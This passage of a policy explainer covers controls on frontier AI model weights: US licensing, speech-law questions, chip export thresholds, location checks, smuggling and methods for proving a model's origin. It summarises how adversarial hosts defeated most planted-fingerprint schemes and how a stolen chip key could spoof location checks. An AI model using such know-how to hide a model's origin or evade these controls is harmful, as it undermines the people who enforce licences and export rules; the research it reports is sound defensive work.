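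The critics are right that the framework lacks features that make a licensing system tolerable, such as published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that the administration had not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a developer could still share a model with other governments. Companies can prepare for even a strict rule if it is published, but the secrecy of this framework prevents that.

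Anthropic and many of its defenders accept that the government should have some power over AI models. Days before the letter, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has no trusted process for assessing models and no proportionate remedies. The 26 June exemption suggests that officials could have taken the milder step of limiting access to approved customers from the start.

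### Bills that would create a formal process

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

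- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a model it judged dangerous.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This is the closest of the three to an ordinary licence.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could learn about a model long before its release. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

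Any of these would give a future order a clearer legal basis than the June letter had, because the government would no longer need to describe a chatbot's answer as an export. They could also apply to American users, whom export law mostly doesn't cover but who could do as much harm with a model as foreign users could, for example by attacking a hospital.

The main provisions Transformer describes apply to developers and their releases, not to people who already have the weights. Approval before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, because the government can later order a company to shut down a service but cannot recall weights that have been released.

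### Whether weights are protected speech

A law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get a licence before they speak.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

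Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A developer would also have trouble identifying whose speech the weights are, for the same reason it would have trouble naming their author in a copyright case.

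Others think weights have a strong claim to First Amendment protection. An essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls language models a special case because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply their strictest test, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models. Supporters can also cite a 2011 Supreme Court decision that treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when the information was prescription sales data.

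The government could still regulate model weights if the First Amendment protected them. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did. This case seems to fit weights better than Bernstein's does. Publishing weights can communicate something, since researchers learn from studying them, but a government worried about cyberattacks would be trying to stop people from running the model. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but denies that the First Amendment blocks them in general.

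Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unsettled whether weights are speech and recommends building speech protections into any licensing law. The Supreme Court set out the usual safeguards in a 1965 case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal and carry the burden of proof there, and the court must rule promptly. These safeguards would be useful even if weights turn out not to be speech, because they would also address the complaints about the June letter, which came without notice, a deadline for a decision or published reasons.

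The letter raised a somewhat different speech question, because Anthropic was selling answers, not trying to publish. Legion argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials". A 1988 law stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in them. The argument may not have helped Legion much, because the 2018 export-control Act has no such exception.

### China and the European Union

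Neither China nor the EU appears to have an export control aimed at model weights in general. China's catalogue of restricted technology exports has included some AI techniques since 2020, such as methods for recommending content to individual users, so a Chinese company might need permission to export a model built on one of them. But the government has let leading developers publish their weights, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

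The EU requires permission to export listed goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including by electronic transmission. Its list has no entry specifically for model weights, but authorities can require a licence for unlisted items intended for certain weapons or military uses. The rules generally exclude technology in the public domain. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer models in Europe but does not control their export.

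An American control on weights would therefore restrict American developers while their Chinese competitors continued to publish. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls and would do better to regulate AI at home. They are probably right about any ability that an open-weight model will match within a few months. A licence requirement is more useful for models well ahead of anything published, and many of those are models that their developers have not offered to foreign customers.

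## Limiting the chips that copies run on

A government that cannot stop a model's weights from spreading may still be able to limit how many copies people run. Copying the file costs little, but each running instance of a one-terabyte model occupies sixteen 80-gigabyte chips. A limit on chips therefore caps the number of instances, whether the operator bought, downloaded or stole the weights.

Chips are easier to keep track of than model files. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. A server with eight of them weighs more than most people, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and draws about ten kilowatts. But the same chips can run any model, so a limit on chips restricts a company's total computing and cannot target a stolen or dangerous model.

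### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to send the chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had long treated selling computing capacity over the internet as outside its rules.

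A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap by putting the duty on the chip supplier. Morrison Foerster explain that anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the duty by not asking how the chips will be used.

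The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, an operator that buys chips for European customers needs a licence if it then gives Chinese customers enough of them to cross the threshold. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one system across several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

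Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if they submit monthly reports.

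AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster's account is narrower and probably more accurate, since the licence applies to supplying chips for a particular use. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the article that AIAIAI.FYI summarises, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The narrower reading may explain this gap, because chips installed in the United States have not left the country.

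### How many copies fit under the threshold

A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip many of the calculations, and the regulations do not count it. Sixteen-bit numbers give the same result because the chip processes them half as fast.

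Each instance of the one-terabyte model takes sixteen H100s, so 760 H100s can run 47 instances. If each instance handled 200 requests at a time, together they could handle 9,400. That would be enough for about 1.35 million people who each kept the model busy for ten minutes a day, if their use were spread evenly over the day. Real users tend to be active at the same hours, so the true number would be lower, but a data centre below the threshold could still serve a large number of people.

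The number of instances depends on the chip and the model, as these approximate figures show.

| Model and chip | Chips allowed | Chips per instance | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, one byte each, on H100s | 760 | 16 | 47 |
| The same model on the newer B200 | 333 | 8 | 41 |
| One trillion weights, half a byte each, on H200s | 760 | 8 | 95 |
| 32 billion weights, one byte each, on H100s | 760 | 1 | 760 |

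The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The threshold covers only processing speed, although inference often depends more on how much memory a chip has and how quickly the chip can read it. A chipmaker could therefore make a chip much better at running large models without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

The same threshold is very restrictive for training. Running at 40% of their top speed on sixteen-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the abandoned 2025 rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. Training a frontier model takes far more chips working together, so a developer would have to either exceed the threshold in one building or link several buildings.

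Inference is easier to divide, because instances do not need to communicate with each other. A Chinese company might rent 760 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and run 470 instances, provided no other Chinese customers were using up the allowance at those sites. But if a single system sent each user's request to the least busy site, the sites might count as linked, since balancing workloads is part of the definition. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond to the rule by training their models at home and running them abroad. The firm has also tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule.

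### Conditions on selling chips to China

Ten months earlier, the government had made it easier to sell some of the same chips directly to China. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to export Nvidia's H200 there. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now reviews applications case by case for chips with fewer than 21,000 units of processing performance and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

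The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions, some of which protect American buyers. For example, the total processing performance of a product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated. Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this makes them subject to a 25% duty.

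Other conditions deal with who will use the chips:

- The exporter must give BIS a list of the customers who will rent the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose parent companies have headquarters there.
- The buyer must check its customers' identities to keep out military and intelligence users and companies under American sanctions.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer weights trained on them to a user whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
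- They also may not give a prohibited user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

The condition on weights is unusual because it still applies after a model is trained. A developer that trained a model on rented H200s and then published the weights would apparently violate the condition, since publication transfers the weights to everyone. That is a problem for the many Chinese developers whose business depends on open-weight models. But the condition covers only weights trained on the chips, so it would not stop someone from using the chips to run weights that another company had trained, including stolen ones.

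BIS would also have trouble detecting a violation inside China. It could refuse later licences, but that would deter only buyers that expect to need more American chips.

These sales could support many more copies than one would expect from the November threshold. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, the limit would allow 200,000 to go to China, enough for 25,000 instances of the half-byte model. China may receive fewer, because BIS can still reject an application, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* questioned whether the Chinese government would let its companies buy the chips. Even so, the two policies do not seem to be parts of a single plan to limit the number of copies Chinese companies can run.

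### How cloud companies check their customers

Both rules depend on data centres knowing who rents their chips. Banks call this kind of check "know your customer". A cloud company would confirm that the customer is a real business, find out who ultimately owns it, and compare the owners with official lists of sanctioned companies. It could then compare how the customer uses the chips with the purpose the customer stated. For example, the company should look more closely if a small advertising agency suddenly rents 700 chips around the clock.

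Ownership is the hardest part to check. A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Singapore, which can hire a consultant in Dubai to open the cloud account. Each of them may have valid documents, and the cloud company may never learn that the Chinese company is behind the account. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, none of which can see the others' records.

A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer uses, but it may not know which model is running on them. Many customers rent whole servers and install their own software, and confidential computing can hide their work even from the provider. Power use and network traffic may help distinguish training from inference, but two models of similar size can produce much the same pattern. Customer checks are therefore more useful for enforcing a limit on a company's total computing than for finding a stolen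 model.

Someone who rents sixteen chips to run one instance is well below the November threshold. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, that instance would cost about $35,000 a month, which a criminal group could afford. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including small ones, and report those training powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have put the proposal into force.

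### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Customer checks do not help if someone has taken the chips out of the data centre and sent them to China. Location verification is meant to detect this. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a private key and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

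greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip appear farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

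The method works well only with a trusted server nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely follow a straight line. Bangkok is about 1,430 kilometres from Singapore, so even along a straight cable, a round trip would take 14.3 milliseconds. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the server could conclude only that the chip was within 2,145 kilometres, a range that includes Sanya in China. An honest owner in Bangkok would need a closer server to prove that its chips were still in Thailand.

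Like attestation, the check also relies on the chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would reply to the server in place of a chip in Shenzhen. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, the server gets no reply, which is suspicious but doesn't reveal where the chip is.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. Customers can choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it out, but a data centre could use it to prove it still has its chips.

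The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from the bill becoming law to require some form of location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with it. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it would do little about chips already exported.

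Some buyers may see location checks as a reason to avoid American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had tracking or remote shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that they had any back door. A signed reply to a timing test does not let anyone switch the chip off, but customers have to trust that Nvidia's software does nothing else.

Location checks and the remote-access rule address different problems. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely will pass every location check because it is where it is supposed to be.

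### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. They could run 62,500 instances of the one-terabyte model at sixteen chips each.

Public trade statistics show that many servers reach China through other countries. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. China therefore counts a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. These figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers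 arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

This is good evidence that many AI servers have reached China through third countries. It is weaker evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure, because a high average price does not show which chips the servers contain, and part of the estimate comes from private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Even if the true figure were a fifth as large, the chips could run 12,500 instances.

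Nanos and colleagues also cite press reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Suppliers and lenders can act faster than the government because they do not need to prove that anyone has broken the law. Their caution also affects data centres with no Chinese customers.

China also makes its own AI chips, and Huawei's chips already support Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese chips are generally slower than Nvidia's best, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many China can produce. But the United States cannot require a licence when one Chinese company sells Chinese chips to another, so it will have less control over how many copies run in China as the supply of these chips grows.

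### Does it still matter who has the weights?

If chips limit the number of instances, a government might focus on chips and worry less about who has the weights. This reasoning is strongest for uses that need very many copies. A country that wanted a million AI agents working at once, in its companies or its armed forces, would need 5,000 instances and 80,000 chips if each instance ran 200 agents. Agents that work on long documents take up more memory, and if each instance ran only sixteen of them, the country would need a million chips. A country with a stolen model and only a few thousand chips would have far too few for either.

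However, the countries most capable of stealing a frontier model tend to have enough chips, so the weights may be the scarcer resource for them. China already has a large number of chips, and a company there could replace its own model with a stolen one on the same machines within hours, without buying or smuggling any hardware.

A fixed limit on chips also becomes less effective as inference becomes more efficient. Halving the size of each weight can double the number of instances the same chips can run, as the table shows. Distillation can reduce the hardware needed even further for some tasks. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student model, which came close to its much larger teacher in mathematics, fits on one H100. If better methods doubled each chip's output every year, a fixed limit of 760 chips would allow eight times as much work after three years. A government could lower the limit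 to compensate, but it would then have to inspect many more ordinary businesses.

Some serious harms need very few copies. A single instance may be enough to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network or to advise someone trying to make a biological weapon. No practical limit on chips would prevent this. Sixteen chips are a small order for a cloud company, and many universities own more. The export rules also do not restrict Americans who run a model at home.

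Chip limits are still worth having where the danger comes from running models at scale, and they slow the training of new models even more than they limit the use of existing ones. But they are a poor reason to spend less on protecting a model that could do great damage running on two servers.

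## Proving where a model came from

Limits on chips apply to all models alike, but anyone who wants to act against a particular model, because it is stolen or breaks a licence, must first show what it is. Provenance is evidence of what a model was derived from and which computers trained or run it. Proving one does not necessarily prove the other. Someone can prove that a model is a fine-tuned version of Llama without knowing where it was fine-tuned, and a complete log of a data centre's chips may not show whose weights they were running.

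Evidence of a model's provenance helps people who can act on it, such as a court hearing a licence dispute or an agency barred from buying models derived from certain developers' work. It does not stop anyone from copying or running the model. Such evidence is currently scarce. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face hosts nearly three million model repositories and that more than 60% of its models have no documented parent. Uploaders can leave the parent model field blank, and nobody checks what they enter.

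### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and a finished model keeps traces of them. For example, reordering a model's internal channels consistently throughout the model doesn't change its answers. Training therefore tends to keep the order that the random numbers produced. If the channels of two models line up, the models almost certainly started from the same random numbers.

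Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, turn this into a probability. They compare the numbers that each model stores for each token and calculate a score, c, for how well the channels line up. For a model with n channels, the highest possible score is n. The chance that an unrelated model would score at least c is at most about:

n! × e<sup>−c²/2</sup>

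The formula includes the factor n! because the test looks for the best match among all n! possible orders. The researchers tried the method on a small Alibaba model with 896 channels, after discarding its token embeddings and retraining it with a different tokenizer. Under the formula, a score below about 102 is not evidence that one model came from another. The retrained model scored 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens of training and 325.9 after 12 billion. The probability of the second score arising by chance was about 1 in 10<sup>20,806</sup>.

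That figure rules out coincidence but does not show which model came first. Two models that started from the same random numbers also count as related, even if neither developer copied the other's finished work.

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between two models' weights on a scale from 0, for identical models, to about 1.57, for unrelated ones. In a test on 83 known pairs of parent and child models, the method detected 98.8% and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs from different developers. PhyloLM, an older method that compares only the models' answers, detected 66.3%. The table gives typical distances from Ritch's tests. Its two columns use different scales, so each figure is best compared with the bottom rows of its own column.

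| Relationship between the two models | Distance between weights | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original and eight-bit copy | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| Original and four-bit copy | 0.258 | 0.272 |
| Original and fine-tuned version | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Original and version with much more general training | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
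| Unrelated, same developer | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated, different developers | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Comparing weights works well after fine-tuning, compression and merging. It becomes less reliable after extensive further training, and it cannot detect distillation, because a student's weights are no closer to its teacher's than an unrelated model's are. Ritch's method missed only one pair, a larger Llama model and a small one that Meta made from it by pruning and then distilling. Zhang and Goldstein's method detected that link, so a negative result from one test is weak evidence of independence.

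Cruder tests are less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that a test comparing models' weights number by number gave weaker results on some heavily fine-tuned models, showed almost no similarity after pruning, and could not read one common type of compressed file. Converting compressed weights back to ordinary numbers first can help. Bin Adil and Aamir did this with a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B in another format, and its similarity score was 0.998 out of 1 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

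A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so anyone who has the parents can solve for the proportions. In one case, the calculated proportions were within 0.011 of the published figures.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a tool for tracing a model's origin can make, so their tool identifies a parent model only when it calculates a probability of at least 90%. It made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. That is encouraging, but a tool with a true error rate of almost 3% could still produce the same result. Even at 1%, checking a suspect against a thousand unrelated models would produce about ten false matches. A match may therefore be a good reason to investigate further but far too weak as evidence for a lawsuit.

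These error rates also come mostly from models that nobody had tried to disguise. Zhang and Goldstein found that adding random noise to the weights ruined a model before it defeated their test, but they acknowledge that some deliberate rearrangements might evade the test. Ritch did not test against an adversary.

### Planting a secret answer

If an owner can only send questions to a service suspected of running a copy of their model, they can't compare its weights with their own. One solution is to train the model before release to give unusual answers to a set of secret questions. These question-and-answer pairs are called fingerprints. The owner later asks the service the same questions and counts how many answers match.

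Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, choose answers that are sensible but uncommon. For each question, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the likeliest ones that together make up 80%, and pick at random from the next three. An unrelated model should then give the chosen answer at most a third of the time. If the owner asks M questions, each with an answer picked from k candidates, and claims the model when more than m answers match, the chance of a false claim is at most:

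e<sup>−(2/M)(m − M/k)²</sup>

With 100 fingerprint questions, three candidate answers for each and a threshold of 60 matches, the chance that an unrelated model would reach the threshold is about 1 in 1.5 million. The threshold allows for the loss of some fingerprints. When researchers planted 1,024 fingerprints in an eight-billion-weight Llama model and then fine-tuned it on other data, 77% survived. When they planted 8,192, more than 60% survived.

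Having many fingerprints is useful because each test may reveal its question to the host, who can then block it. An owner can also plant a different set in each customer's copy, which might have helped Mistral identify which customer leaked its model. Customers could compare their copies to find the differences, so the researchers put each fingerprint in a random selection of copies. In their simulations with three customers working together, this almost always identified at least one of them when there were more than about 2,000 fingerprints.

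Designers usually test these schemes against fine-tuning, compression and merging, but a host that is trying to avoid detection is a much harder test. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes by filtering or altering the model's inputs and outputs, while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. They defeated eight completely, including the one with the 1,024 fingerprints, and the other two 94% and 65% of the time. Planted answers are therefore better at catching careless licence-breakers than determined thieves.

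The fingerprints usually don't pass to a distilled model either, because a rival is unlikely to ask the secret questions. A watermark, which is a faint statistical pattern throughout a model's answers, is more likely to pass. A provider can create one by, for instance, making the model slightly favour a secret list of tokens. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which distilled models learned the pattern from the original model's answers, so the original's owner could look for it in the distilled models' answers. The provider has to add the watermark before the rival collects the answers, and the rival can weaken it by rewording them.

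### Comparing ordinary answers

Even without a planted signal, an investigator can compare two models' answers to the same questions. This worked in June 2024, when people noticed that a model called Llama3-V could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions in the same way as an earlier model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The developers of Llama3-V had not credited the earlier model, and they withdrew their own after public scrutiny.

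Most models have no such rare skill, and models from different developers often answer alike. In Ritch's tests, unrelated models from the same developer gave more similar answers than distilled students and their teachers did. *TokenPrint* (2026) tried to identify the base models of five students distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Among 33 candidates, it ranked the right one first for one student and second for the other four. That would help an investigator decide which weights to ask for, but it would not prove which model the student came from.

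Of these approaches, only comparing answers might detect distillation without preparation by the teacher's developer. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) trained a Llama model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from a Mistral model. The detection score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 before training to 0.88 afterward. Three other methods produced no useful signal. The result is promising, but it comes from one small student trained on one kind of question. A company accused of distilling a frontier model would probably have used several teachers and much other data.

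### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Alibaba's Qwen?

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and then training it further.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of a model, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. It compared these curves for four types of weights. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also showed that the curves barely changed in several models whose developers openly say they built on earlier ones, including one that Alibaba had expanded in much the same way as Huawei was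 accused of doing.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the charge the next day. The lab said it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, as Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. That reasonably explains the notice, because developers can reuse the code that runs a model without using its weights.

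It doesn't explain the correlation. Zhang and Goldstein later found that the accusers' method, published anonymously, caught 99.2% of related models in a standard benchmark at a 1% false alarm rate. However, the method reduces billions of weights to a few short curves, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. Similar designs and training methods might explain part of the resemblance.

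The dispute was never clearly settled. The Decoder reports that the analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remains. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the numbers at the time. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of "unclear origin". The evidence makes derivation a serious possibility, but it is too indirect to prove misconduct. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-14B allowed others to build on it if they kept the required notices, so the main issue was whether Huawei had told the truth about training its own model. Huawei could have answered that question with a training record that outsiders could check.

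### Proving a training history

A record of a model's training would let an auditor repeat small parts of the training and check whether they give the stated results. For example, if a developer says it trained a model from scratch in 10,000 segments of equal length, the auditor could rerun a few segments and compare the results with the record. Shavit proposed a system of this kind in 2023, and later work has filled in many of the details.

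1. At the end of each segment, the developer saves a checkpoint. *ReplayAudit* (2026) explains that the weights alone are not enough. The auditor also needs the training program's running averages, its place in the data and the state of its random number generator, or the repeated training may take a different path.
2. The developer publishes hashes of the checkpoints and of the training data in order. It can no longer change either without the auditor noticing.
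3. The auditor then chooses 100 segments at random. In *SciCheck* (2026), the choice depends on a random number that does not exist until the developer has published the hashes, so the developer cannot prepare only the segments that the auditor will check.
4. For each segment, the auditor loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so *SciCheck* allows a small gap relative to how far the weights moved.

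Suppose the developer started from a rival's model and invented the first 500 checkpoints to hide it. If the auditor repeats segment 212, the resulting weights will not be close to the invented checkpoint that is supposed to follow. A sample of 100 segments has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of the 500 false ones. If only ten segments were false, the chance would be about 10%, so a short period of secret training would probably go undetected.

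The developer might also present the rival's weights as its own random starting point, which would make every later segment genuine. The auditor therefore always has to check the starting point, for example by regenerating the random numbers from an agreed seed. *OVIG* (2026) verifies two fixed points in the history before drawing any samples. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) suggested testing whether a checkpoint has memorized the data that the record places just before it, since models tend to memorize their most recent training data.

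Repeating 100 of the 10,000 segments takes about 1% of the original computing, or $780,000 for a training run that cost $78 million. Storage may be a bigger problem. A common training method keeps two extra numbers for every weight, often four bytes each. A checkpoint of the one-terabyte model would then take about nine terabytes, and 10,000 checkpoints would take 90,000 terabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by sampling checkpoints after each pass through the data and deleting the rest, but this helps little if the model sees most of its data only once.

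The auditor also has to see the weights and the data, which a frontier developer would be reluctant to allow. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the segments in a data centre that both sides trust. It would need to be as secure as the developer's own, since it would hold many copies of the weights.

None of this shows which computers trained the model. To show this, Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, ideally signed by the chip through attestation. An inspector could match those hashes to the training record and ask the developer about any that do not match. A developer could still train in secret on chips the inspector did not know about, so the inspector would also need a reliable list of chips.

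No developer or government appears to use such a scheme to prove where a frontier model came from. *ReplayAudit* deals with a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model, which is a much smaller job than training a frontier model. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away.

### A private thief and a service that asks for papers

Oesch and colleagues note that watermarks and fingerprints do nothing to prevent private use of a stolen model. If a thief runs the model on private servers and tells nobody, the owner has no weights to compare and no service to query, and the thief will not submit a training record. Watermarks and fingerprints become useful only if the thief sells access or posts the file, and an intelligence agency has no need to do either.

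A thief without chips would have to rent them. A cloud company could refuse to run any model without a signed certificate giving its hash, its developer and its parent model. Only the owner and approved customers could use the owner's certificate, and it would no longer match if the thief changed the model's hash by fine-tuning it. If the thief claimed that the stolen model was a version of a published one, the company could compare the weights and find no match. If the thief claimed to have trained it from scratch, the company could ask for a training record, which would be very difficult to fake well enough to pass an audit.

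A distilled model could pass the audit, because its developer really did train it. The training record would include the teacher model's answers, but the auditor might not recognise them, because text does not come with proof of who wrote it.

The company would also turn away many honest customers. Most models on Hugging Face lack a documented parent, and a hospital or university would need a new certificate each time it fine-tuned a model. For customers who install their own software, the company would have to inspect what they load or require attestation. It would lose business to competitors that didn't require proof of origin, which is a reason for governments to apply the rule to all cloud companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists legal liability for platforms that host models without attestation as one way to do so. Even if every cloud company obeyed the rule, it would not stop a thief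 who owned sixteen suitable chips from running a stolen model on them.

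## What control remains after weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download them instead of having to steal them. The developer can delete its own download page, but not the copies other people have saved. Any remaining control depends on what the developer did before the release, or on companies and governments that control something else the user needs, such as chips.

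### Why a release cannot be undone

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is among the largest open-weight models, but anyone with a fast connection can download it within hours and keep it on one disk. Forkast, a news site, points out that people can then post the file elsewhere and run it on machines with no outside connection.

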